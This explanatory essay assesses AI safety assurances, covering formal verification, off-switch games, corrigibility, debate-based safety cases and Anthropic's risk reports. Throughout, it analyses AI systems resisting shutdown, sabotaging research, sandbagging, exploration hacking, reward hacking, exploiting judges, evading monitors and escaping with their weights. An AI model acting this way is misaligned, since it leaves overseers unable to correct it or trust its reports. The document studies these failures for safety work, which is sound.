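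They still have limits. The robot has to discover the wet floor before an emergency, so it should test its brakes regularly. If it first detects a runner at 8 metres, the runner is already too close for any backup to help. The proof also assumes that the sensors detect everyone within 8 metres, an assumption engineers often leave unstated. In a busy warehouse, a robot that stops whenever someone is within 8 metres may hardly move. Cars are harder still, because switching off the controller on a motorway is itself dangerous. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore proposes a backup system for the car with a smaller safety specification that depends on weaker assumptions about the road.

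Suppose a bank wants a certificate that its chatbot will never talk a customer into a ruinous investment. The world model has to cover what customers might do after reading a message. If it allows for everything a person could conceivably do, then some customer might make a ruinous investment after any message, even a greeting, and the verifier has to reject every message. To approve anything, the bank needs a narrower model, and someone has to show that no real customer's behavior falls outside it. For the robot, a limit on walking speed is enough to narrow the model. Nobody knows of a similar limit on how much a well-chosen sentence can influence a person, especially when the writer is more persuasive than anyone psychologists have studied.

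The specification is a problem too. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* itself gives harmful advice as an example of something hard to formalise, because the harm depends on many facts about the world and people disagree about borderline cases. The bank could use something measurable instead, such as complaints, but a capable chatbot might then learn to prevent complaints without preventing losses.

Run-time checks don't make the certificate reliable. A robot can measure the effect of a wet floor, but a manipulated customer may look just like a satisfied one to a chatbot's checks, and the loss may appear years later. If the backup is an employee who can switch the chatbot off, the chatbot might persuade the employee too.

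Some defenders accept much of this and recommend the approach for electricity grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots. If an AI is too persuasive to talk to safely, they suggest asking it only formal questions and requiring a proof that its answer is the only correct one, so that it can only give that answer or refuse. This would deal with persuasion by ruling out ordinary conversation, so it doesn't help a bank that wants to sell a chatbot. Critics are frustrated that advocates cite powerful general-purpose AI to show that guarantees are needed, but cite well-understood, closed domains to show that they are possible.

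### Keeping to the contract and being safe

Even with a good model, a proof may establish the wrong property. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, distinguish compliance (a system's records satisfy the agreed terms) from safety (the world is as the parties intended).

In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros including fees, allows the agent to send the passport only to the consulate, and requires each hotel to have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. Before each use of a tool, the agent must supply a proof that the action respects all these terms. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof is wrong. It blocks the agent from booking an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission, and from sending the passport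 to a stranger after a malicious email.

The proof establishes that the records comply with the contract at every moment, whatever the agent is trying to do. It assumes that the proof checker is sound, that the models of the tools cover everything the tools can do, that the Airlock works as designed, and that the Airlock's own control routine, which runs between the agent's actions, respects the terms. Inferring safety from compliance requires two more assumptions. Let w be the state of the world and s the records, and let ρ(w, s) mean "the records correctly describe the world" and C(s) mean "the records satisfy the contract".

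- Fidelity: if ρ(w, s) is true before an action, it stays true during and after it.
- Adequacy: if ρ(w, s) and C(s) are both true, the world is safe in the sense the parties intended.

Suppose the records show bookings of 1,980 euros, and a hotel then adds a 60-euro cleaning fee. The recorded payments are within the budget, but the family has paid 2,040 euros. Fidelity has failed because the records no longer describe what the family has spent. The contract can prevent this by recording the most that each hotel could charge and having the payment provider refuse anything higher. The family then depends on the provider to enforce the limit.

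Adequacy can fail even if every record is accurate. If the contract doesn't mention location, the agent can comply by booking excellent hotels 80 kilometres from where the family wants to be. Engineers call this the gap between a specification, which they can build a machine to meet, and a requirement, which is about the world the machine works in. IronFleet's missing rule about repeated requests left the same kind of gap. A more capable agent may make the problem worse because, as Ciliberto and colleagues note, an agent that optimises within the terms will exploit the differences between those terms and the intention.

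To rate a hotel, both parties choose an AI model and a prompt in advance and agree to treat the model's verdict on the photos and reviews as the truth. The contract therefore guarantees only a recorded rating of 7, which flattering photos could be enough to produce even if the hotel is bad.

The invoice company could use the same method by requiring a proof that each payment goes to an approved account and matches an open purchase order. If the agent had no other way to move money, this would stop it from obeying a hidden instruction to pay a stranger, or from emptying the company's account into another that it chose itself. The company's original figure excludes both scenarios. But the proof would not stop a fraudster who had tricked a clerk into approving an account and a purchase order, because the payment would match the company's records.

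### What the UK programme has verified

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, has backed this line of work with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple directed it at first, and Nora Ammann, another contributor to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has since taken over. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027.

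ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme originally planned to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, with a "gatekeeper" checking what it did. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine research teams that were to develop quantitative safety guarantees for such uses. The programme has since changed direction because, as Ammann explains in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof. It also cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications, though the first-round projects continue to their scheduled end. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, now lists eight new projects,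 all in cybersecurity.

Ammann relies on earlier successes as evidence that verification works in practice. In HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Neither the revised plan nor the programme page mentions a finished AI system that Safeguarded AI has verified. The team behind the page's featured project, on pharmaceutical supply chains, has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of how the chains work. It is still building and testing applications with industrial partners.

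ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), lists its exclusions unusually openly. It covers only attacks that exploit the behaviour of code, and leaves out those that rely on tricking employees, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers or physical side channels. By its estimate, the attacks it covers account for 30–40% of the total cost of cyberattacks. Stopping all of them would therefore leave 60–70% of the present cost, and some attackers would probably switch to the excluded methods.

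Even within that scope, ARIA expects some proofs to fall short, because a specification may be incomplete, a threat model may omit a real attack, and unverified components may not behave as assumed. The call therefore sets out eight-week cycles, starting in September 2026. In each cycle, teams build and verify a component for six weeks, an independent team attacks it for one week, and the last week is for reviewing the results and choosing the next target.

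AI may soon greatly reduce the work of producing proofs. Verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4 took about 27 person-years, whereas in a 2025 benchmark that ARIA cites, off-the-shelf language models produced verified programs for 82% of formal specifications in one programming language and 27% in another. Ammann expects that as verification grows, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, and the programme is funding tools to help people examine them. The attackers' reports could show whether examining them is enough. Most of the bugs in the 2017 study came from a missing rule or an unverified connection. If most successful attacks exploit these gaps too, more proofs of the same kind won't stop them.

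## Judging alignment arguments that assume sound objectives or low stakes

The warehouse robot's proof shows that there are limits on what the robot can do, whatever its aims. An alignment argument is about a system's aims, and is meant to show that the system won't cause serious harm even though it could. Such arguments often assume that the system's objective is close to what people want, or that a few mistakes can't do much damage before someone corrects them.

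### Why an uncertain machine might keep its off switch

A machine with a goal usually has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, showed that this reason can disappear if the machine is unsure what people want. In their game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U. The robot tries to maximise that value but doesn't know U, while the person does. The robot has three options:

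- It can act at once and bypass the person, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

A rational person allows the action if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth U or 0, whichever is larger, written max(U, 0). For every possible U, this is at least U and at least 0, so the same is true on average:

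E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

E is the average over the robot's beliefs about U. The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the best alternative. The robot never does worse by waiting, and it does better if it thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the company's invoice agent is considering paying a supplier early to get a discount. The agent believes the payment is equally likely to be worth +2 or −10 to the company, because the supplier may be about to go bankrupt. Paying at once is worth −4 on average. Waiting is worth 1 on average, because half the time the company gains 2 and otherwise someone presses the switch, for a value of 0. The difference of 5 is the harm the agent expects the person to prevent. In general, waiting beats acting by E[max(−U, 0)], where U is the action's value to the company. This is large only if the agent gives significant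 weight to the possibility of harm.

The person also has to choose well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −2, and the person makes the wrong choice with probability e. Acting at once is worth 4 on average and waiting is worth 5 − 6e, so the robot would bypass anyone who is wrong more than one time in six. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person is only partly rational, the robot will keep its switch only if it is uncertain. That proof assumes the person and the robot start from the same known probabilities,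 which the paper describes as unlikely in practice.

A robot with no idea what people want is useless, so designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the person is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources, and then decide for itself.

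### When the machine's beliefs leave out the truth

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the approach behind the off-switch game, a machine learns a person's goals from what the person does. Carey (2017) objected in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the machine's incentive to wait depends on its beliefs being right.

| The agent's beliefs about U | Acting at once | Waiting | Gain from waiting |
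|---|---|---|---|
| +2 or −10, equally likely | −4 | 1 | 5 |
| +2 or +5, equally likely | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| +2 or +5 at 49.5% each, −10 at 1% | 3.365 | 3.465 | 0.1 |

Suppose the true value is −10. In the second row, the agent has ruled this out, so it sees no benefit in letting anyone check. If the company would lose even 0.01 by waiting, the agent acts and the company loses 10. If someone did reach the switch, the agent would have to treat the press as a mistake. The same failure can happen when the agent hasn't ruled out the truth completely. In the third row, it gives −10 a 1% chance and still acts if the company would lose more than 0.1 by waiting.

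People need an off switch most when a machine's objective is wrong, but a wrong objective also removes the machine's incentive to keep the switch. UBS's insurance on its mortgage securities likewise failed when it was needed most.

In Carey's example, a programming error gives the machine's reward function a plus sign instead of a minus in 10% of cases. The error is harmful in half of those cases, so 5% of the time the machine doesn't follow its instructions and causes a loss of 50. The average loss of 2.5 exceeds the machine's maximum benefit of 2, so people would be better off without it. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty machine doesn't follow that either.

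Carey then tries several repairs. Forcing the machine to obey the shutdown instruction works until the machine finds a way to avoid situations where someone could give that instruction. If designers reward the machine for shutting down, it shuts itself down even when nothing is wrong. If they set the reward so that it is indifferent to being switched off, even a trivial gain from avoiding shutdown, such as a use for the switch's spare parts, is enough to make it do so.

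This doesn't refute the theorem. Carey agrees that it holds if the machine's beliefs and reward function contain no errors, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left the effects of a wrong model to future work. Designing the machine to give some weight to every possible objective may not prevent such errors. Carey argues that no computer can reason over all of them, so designers will use shortcuts that may contain errors. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the related argument that an agent that treats its goal as settled will see human intervention only as interference, and not as something it could learn from.

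Someone who relies on such an argument should ask which objectives the machine considers possible, and what it would do if the true one were not among them. These questions are hard to answer for today's language models, because their developers don't give them an explicit list of possible objectives with probabilities. The theorem is therefore a reason to build machines that have such a list, but it isn't evidence about the models people use now.

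Carey would prefer a shutdown mechanism that depends on a small, simple module engineers can verify, and that still works if the rest of the system has serious errors. The machine would also need a slight incentive to keep the module and none to remove it. Carey thought this was feasible but did not show how.

### Ranking obedience above the task

Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction. It shuts down when asked, neither blocks the off switch nor presses it itself, creates only successors that behave the same way, and otherwise gets on with its task. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, doesn't try to derive this behaviour from uncertainty about what people want. The agent instead maximises a weighted sum of five scores, in order of priority:

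1. Waiting for approval.
2. Keeping the off switch working.
3. Telling the truth.
4. Avoiding irreversible effects.
5. Doing the task.

Suppose the weights are 100, 70, 60, 50 and 1, and the task score runs from −10 to 10. Waiting scores +1 and acting without approval scores −1, so the agent loses 200 points by acting. It could gain at most 190 points in return: 120 for truthfulness, 50 for avoiding irreversible effects and 20 for the task. So the agent waits, even if it is sure that the person will make the wrong decision.

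This answers part of Carey's objection. A sign error in the task score can't make the agent bypass anyone, because the whole task is worth at most 20 points. But the agent now has to have the other four scores right. Nayebi's theorem for learned scores limits the chance that the agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible in a single round:

chance of violation ≤ C × (planning error + 4 × scoring error)

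C is the sum of 1/margin over three safety margins, one of which is the 10 points between 190 and 200. If the other two are 50 and 5, C is 0.32. With perfect planning, a scoring error of 0.1 points puts the upper limit on the chance of violation at 13%. At 0.8 points, the limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Raising the weights widens the margins but also magnifies any error in the scores those weights multiply.

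The abstract describes the errors in the scores as mean-squared errors, which are averages, but the theorem requires the learned total to be close to the true one in every possible history, which is much harder to achieve. The theorem would not cover an agent whose obedience score was accurate on nearly all inputs but wrong for shutdown requests in Japanese. Nayebi accepts that the remaining problem is whether the training data cover enough cases and whether the scores generalise to new ones, so the guarantee still depends on there being no harmful distribution shift.

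An obedient agent can also do harm if the person whose approval it waits for approves the wrong things. Nayebi proves that people benefit by assuming that the overseer switches the agent off whenever the available evidence favours it, and that shutting down is not itself expected to do harm. Over many rounds, Nayebi's limit is informative only if the lowest task value over time is at least the highest value of any single step, which seems very hard to satisfy. If an attacker rewrites the agent, no program can decide in every case whether the altered agent will ever break the rules, though checks over a limited number of steps are still possible.

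Even so, some of these assumptions look easier to meet than the one they replace. Recording whether an agent waited for approval is far easier than recording whether it has understood what people want. Truthfulness and irreversible effects are harder to score. Nayebi says current measures work for chats of about 4,000 tokens, but that agents working for hours will need richer data.

### Making mistakes cheap

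A developer who can't be sure of a system's objective can try to arrange things so that mistakes do little harm. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, set out this idea in 2021 in *low stakes alignment*. In a low-stakes setting, people care about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain, and very little about any small number of decisions.

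Distribution shift is less of a problem when the stakes are low. The system may do badly for a while after the inputs change, but retraining on the new inputs eventually corrects it, and the total harm done in the meantime is small.

Christiano measures this with three quantities. The largest difference that a single decision can make is ρ, the number of decisions before retraining takes effect is k, and the total number of decisions is T. The aim is to do worse than an aligned system by no more than O(ρk√T) in total. This is called a regret bound, and the O means that it holds up to a constant factor. With a factor of 1, a million decisions give these limits:

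| Largest loss from one decision (ρ) | Decisions before retraining (k) | Limit on total loss | Average per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 100 | $1 million | $1 |
| $10 | 10,000 | $100 million | $100 |
| $1 million | 100 | $100 billion | $100,000 |

The bound in the second row guarantees nothing, because a million decisions that lose at most $10 each can't lose more than $10 million anyway. The bound is useful only once T is larger than k², so slow retraining can make it worthless even if each mistake is cheap. In the third row, the decisions themselves are too dangerous.

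For the invoice company, ρ depends mostly on the agent's permissions. An agent that can pay at most $500 to an approved supplier is probably in a low-stakes setting. If it can also change suppliers' bank details, one decision could misdirect payments for months.

Besides assuming that each mistake does little harm, Christiano assumes a perfect objective, meaning that someone can score each decision correctly during retraining. He also assumes that AI systems can't corrupt the training process or seize control before retraining changes them. Mathematicians have proved the √T bound for a class of simple training problems that does not include neural networks, and Christiano gives only informal reasons to expect something similar for neural networks. He adds that a low-stakes world can still be frightening, because things can go badly wrong without any single disaster if every big change takes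 thousands of small steps and people understand none of them.

### A safety case based on debate

The most detailed attempt to build a safety case on low stakes comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman agent to do its AI research. They focus on the risk that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

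The company trains the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards it. A person may be unable to check a long piece of software, but can settle a narrow dispute about which version of a library it uses. If the debaters can always narrow their disagreement to a point like that, an honest debater should win. The developer then has to defend four claims:

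1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither debater could do much better by playing differently.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. While the agent is in use, continued retraining keeps its error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. At that error rate, the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

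Because the judge is imperfect, the regret bound becomes O(ρk√T + ρε′T). With ρ at $10, k at 100 and ε′ at 1%, the second term adds $100,000 over the first million decisions. It grows in proportion to T, so it equals the first term at 100 million decisions and exceeds it after that. Retraining can't remove it, because the judge keeps rewarding the same mistakes.

Buhl and colleagues say the argument is not strong with current techniques. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using debate or similar methods in production.

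### Whether training leads to honest play

The first claim could fail through exploration hacking, in which a debater avoids trying certain strong arguments so that training never reinforces them. To rule this out, the developer needs an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the model isn't passing up rewards it could have won. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to get one. One of their suggestions is to freeze one debater and train the other against it. If the frozen debater's rewards barely fall, it was probably already playing well. But both debaters are versions of the same model, so the second might be avoiding strong arguments too.

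One clear advantage of an exploration guarantee is that the developer would not need to define or detect scheming, only to show that the model was trying to win. But showing this would be of little use without also showing that winning required honesty.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on this kind of oversight should centre on learning. The original result on debate concerned which answers a judge could check if both sides played perfectly, and it doesn't imply that ordinary training will produce debaters who play that way.

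Early experiments with debate training have had mixed results. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Wells and colleagues improved accuracy in mathematics by training with a weaker AI judge, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues provided the first evidence that debate training leads to less reward hacking than a standard method that uses AI feedback. Reward hacking is when a model gets rewards without doing what its developers wanted.

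### Fragile arguments

A dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts so hard that neither side can find the flaw in the argument. Under older debate rules, an honest opponent could know that something was wrong but fail to show where. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has appeared in experiments as well as in theory.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes the protocol that the safety case relies on to prevent this. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then has to pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low. If neither side can locate the flaw in a false argument, the estimator can assign low probabilities that the prover can't show to be wrong, and the prover loses.

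Some correct arguments also lose, because the protocol can confirm an answer only if the argument for it is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't change the conclusion. When an argument is unstable, the protocol gives no answer instead of a false one. This exclusion therefore makes the system less useful but not less safe, provided the developers accept having no answer, and a company in a hurry might act without one. The company's exclusion of fraud is worse, because its agent can pay a fraudulent invoice without any sign that the guarantee no longer applies.

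An early version of the protocol's main theorem was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since corrected it.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), by four of the same researchers, later improved on the protocol. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and a debater says 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 don't support it, so checking one at random exposes the lie about a quarter of the time. If the debater had said 50, the claim could be false because just one of those papers doesn't support it, and a random check might find that paper only one time in 50. Under the new protocol, a debater who offers such a fragile argument loses at once.

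If the debaters break a claim down three times in this way, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, and about 300 debates give a 99% chance of catching it. Checking everything would take nearly a million judgements.

The new guarantee holds for each question separately, not just on average over many questions like the older one. Honest play is also the best strategy whatever the opponent does, so it should be easier to train. But the new protocol covers the same class of stable problems. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it only collects people's judgements and uses no knowledge of how people reach them. Fragile arguments will therefore remain excluded unless researchers make further assumptions about human judgement.

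### The judges

A judge's random mistakes should average out over training, but systematic ones won't, and a debater can learn to exploit them. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. In their plan, a model that imitates human judges decides most debates. That model could also be scheming, perhaps with the agent it judges.

Carro and colleagues tested human and AI judges on lesser-known facts about science and technology. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single AI adviser made no significant difference. With weighted voting among several people, accuracy rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%. Results were less consistent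 for AI judges. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

These results are encouraging for debate in general but not for the second claim. The human judges chose correctly between two options only 58% of the time, and a safety case would need a far lower error rate. However, these judges weren't experts, and the debates had only three short rounds. The mixed results for AI judges matter more, since a company would use a model to judge most of its debates.

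Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether debate helps a weaker AI judge reward a stronger model correctly, which is closer to what the safety case requires. One model solved a programming or logic problem and another criticised the answer. Compared with hearing only from the model that wrote the answer, debate helped in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can test both conditions before relying on a judge.

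*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even when a debate reaches the right answer, a debater can select and frame true evidence to influence how the judge interprets it or what the judge decides later. Rewarding only correct verdicts would not prevent this.

### Is internal AI research low-stakes?

Buhl and colleagues imagine two copies of the system. One answers developers' questions but can't run code. The other works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The paper goes through several debates, and the developers use it only if it passes all of them.

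The researchers think this setting is plausibly low-stakes. The system can affect the outside world only through its answers and papers, unless it escapes. Retraining removes the bad actions that debate catches, and the resets make it hard to carry a plan from one run to the next. The questions exclude value judgements, on which people may be more biased. The researchers also assume the system isn't extremely superhuman. They then argue that sabotaging a paper would take a minimum number of bad actions, and that the agent's error rate is too low for it to take that many in one run.

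An average error rate doesn't support the last step on its own. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, 1 in 1,000 actions is bad on average, and sabotage takes five bad actions. If bad actions occur independently, about 0.4% of runs will contain five or more. But a scheming agent could behave perfectly in 80% of its runs and take five bad actions in each of the rest. It would then sabotage one paper in five with the same average error rate. It could choose at random each time, so resetting its memory wouldn't stop it. The developer therefore needs to limit the number of bad actions in each run as well as the average over many runs.

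Buhl and colleagues list several things that would defeat the low-stakes claim:

- Retraining makes the agent more capable, so sabotage takes fewer actions.
- The agent misleads its readers over a long period with statements that are technically true.
- The agent interferes with the resets, or copies of it coordinate without communicating because they reason alike.
- The company doesn't follow its own procedure, for example by skipping retraining.

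Repeating the debates doesn't help much against a misleading paper that exploits a bias all the judges share, because the paper will probably pass every debate.

The stakes also depend on what people do with the papers. If developers release a more powerful model because one paper reported a false result about a safety method, the damage could be enormous, and retraining the agent would not undo the release. Buhl and colleagues hope that early systems could do essential alignment research under these conditions, but a false result might matter most in that research. A company could keep the stakes lower by having people reproduce any result before basing an important decision on it.

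### Ideas for high stakes

Buhl and colleagues accept that the low-stakes claim probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. The fourth claim then fails by definition. The third fails too, because retraining comes too late if a single error is catastrophic. The developer therefore has to show in advance that the system won't behave differently in use.

One of the researchers' two ideas for extending the argument is to have the system propose many possible actions and to debate them before it carries any out. If each proposal independently had a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that three would all be harmful is one in a million. But proposals from one model are likely to share its faults, and the researchers expect the idea to repair the fourth claim only partly.

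The other idea is to reuse the methods that an exploration guarantee would need. A tool that finds the circumstances in which a model behaves badly could also produce training examples much closer to the situations the model will face in use. Buhl and colleagues add that a system proven to make few errors may well be aligned in a fuller sense, because people may be better at noticing severe errors, so that only minor ones remain. They are far from confident in any of this. The argument about severe errors seems weakest for a scheming system, which would choose the errors that matter most and take the most care to hide them.

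## Judging assurances limited to present AI models

Safety cases based on debate are still mostly plans, but developers have to decide now whether the models they have are safe to use. They often argue that a model can't cause a catastrophe without someone noticing, whatever its aims. This argument can be convincing, but it applies only to the models developers have tested.

### How an argument from inability expires

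The invoice company could argue that its agent will never write a program that pays every open invoice twice, because the agent can't write programs. As long as that is true, it is better evidence than 30,000 clean tests, since it holds even if the agent is scheming. But the argument no longer applies once the company installs the successor model, which can write programs.

To argue that a model lacks the ability to cause a harm, a developer has to show that the harm requires some ability, that the model did badly on tests of that ability, and that the tests showed the best the model could do. The last point is the hardest to check, because a model might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or its testers might have given it worse tools than its users will have.

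A reader can roughly estimate how long the argument will last. Suppose a dangerous project would take a skilled person 200 hours, and models can manage tasks of up to 12.5 hours. The project is 16 times that length, so the limit would have to double four times to reach it. The argument lasts about 16 months if the limit doubles every four months, and about eight if it doubles every two.

If the 12.5 hours is a time horizon of the kind METR measures, it requires success half the time. Both estimates are then too generous, because a saboteur may need to succeed only once. The measurement may also be too uncertain to use. Depending on how METR counted cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol was either about four doublings short of a 200-hour project or already past it.

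Once the argument no longer holds, the developer needs a different one, for instance that monitoring would catch the model doing harm or that the model has no harmful goals. Anthropic's reports have relied increasingly on such arguments since 2025.

### From the pilot to Mythos Preview

In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) argued that its frontier models of summer 2025 posed no significant "sabotage risk", the risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report excluded harm in which people's deliberate actions play a central part, as well as lesser faults such as flattering users or writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

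Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and its closing section set conditions for applying the verdict to later models. The verdict did not extend to Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, even though Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) treats this scope as part of Anthropic's argument, which is sensible because a rule about which models the verdict covers can be wrong like any other claim.

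Two groups checked the pilot. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the project, a separate team at Anthropic had all the same information and wrote a critique. METR saw an unredacted version and could question staff in many parts of the company. Both groups disagreed with some details but agreed that the risk was very low.

In February 2026, Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 and again excluded harm driven mainly by people. In its company-wide report that month, it made an explicit claim of inability, arguing that the models had limited skill at opaque reasoning (reasoning they don't write down) and at long software tasks. It also considered whether sandbagging could have distorted those results. The report describes monitoring and security as well, so the case did not depend on inability alone.

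The next model, Mythos Preview, was much more capable. In its report on the model, which it corrected in April 2026, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and said it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low.

| Report | Models | Stated risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2025 | Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
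| Spring 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than before |
| System card, June 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2 | Low |

The risk rose at least once while the main label stayed the same, so a reader who checked only for "very low" would have missed the increase. The labels are also easy to confuse. The summary of the June system card, a document about a model's abilities and tests, at first gave the risk as "low". Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" on 25 June to match the body of the text, and seven weeks later it deliberately chose "low".

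### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as they stood on 15 July. The most capable models it covers are Mythos 5 and Model 2, which Anthropic uses internally and has no plans to release. The report addresses three dangers: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and biological and chemical weapons.

The case about misalignment uses several distinctions. Misalignment is pervasive if it appears across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it, and context-dependent if the triggering conditions are narrow enough for testers to miss. It is known if Anthropic has reason to think it exists. There are eight main claims:

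| Claim | Explanation |
|---|---|
| 1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | In tests, they are poor at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising what they do |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | This concerns catastrophes, not everyday misconduct |
| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | The evidence comes from earlier models, training methods and alignment tests |
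| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | Anthropic is less confident of this than of claim 3 |
| 5. Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | A model would have to plan so much that monitors should catch it at least once |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | This depends partly on claim 1 |
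| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | Eight routes to catastrophe stand for the rest |
| 8. The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Someone might, for example, have tampered with the training data |

Claim 3 combines four weaker arguments. Anthropic thinks two of them make such misalignment "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Suppose the evidence for each argument would miss a badly misaligned model 30% of the time. If the misses are independent, all four would miss it 0.8% of the time. But if they could share a cause, such as the model behaving well whenever it suspects a test, all four could miss it as much as 30% of the time.

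For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic multiplies the chance that it exists, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm that safeguards would not stop. Claim 1 affects two of these factors. Suppose testing suggests a 1 in 1,000 chance of pervasive misalignment, and monitors are expected to stop half the harm. A model with strong covert capabilities could have hidden its aims during testing, so the chance might really be 1 in 100, and the monitors might stop nothing. Expected harm would then be 20 times higher. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi notes that Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if claim 1 did.

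Claim 1, an argument from inability, is therefore the assumption to watch. Anthropic acknowledges, among other limitations, that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, that evaluation awareness may be more common than it thinks, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Each of these would make the stated risk too low. Anthropic doesn't quantify any of them, so a reader can't tell how much the label already allows for them.

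A separate section lists what the misalignment case excludes. According to thezvi, the case covers only risks from present models, including ways they could corrupt future ones. It also leaves out honest mistakes and careless code. He considers this omission a serious gap because a recent series of failures at OpenAI did mostly incidental harm and still damaged the company's training process.

Thezvi also disputes claim 7. The eight routes include poisoning a future model's training data, escaping with a copy of its own weights, and undermining decisions in major governments. Anthropic prepared for these eight and then showed that it could deal with them. By thezvi's reasoning, this would be good evidence that it could deal with other dangers only if it had not known the eight in advance.

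### From "very low" to "low"

The eight claims are meant to support a rating of "very low", but Anthropic assigned "low" because it had become less certain. By thezvi's reading, claim 8 ruled out "very low" anyway, since a total can't be lower than one of its parts.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents and was also less confident because its tests no longer registered gains in capability. If a model already gets nearly everything right on a test, its successor can't score much higher, even if it is far more capable. A developer may therefore become unable to show that its models lack dangerous abilities before any model becomes dangerous, because it can no longer measure how close they are.

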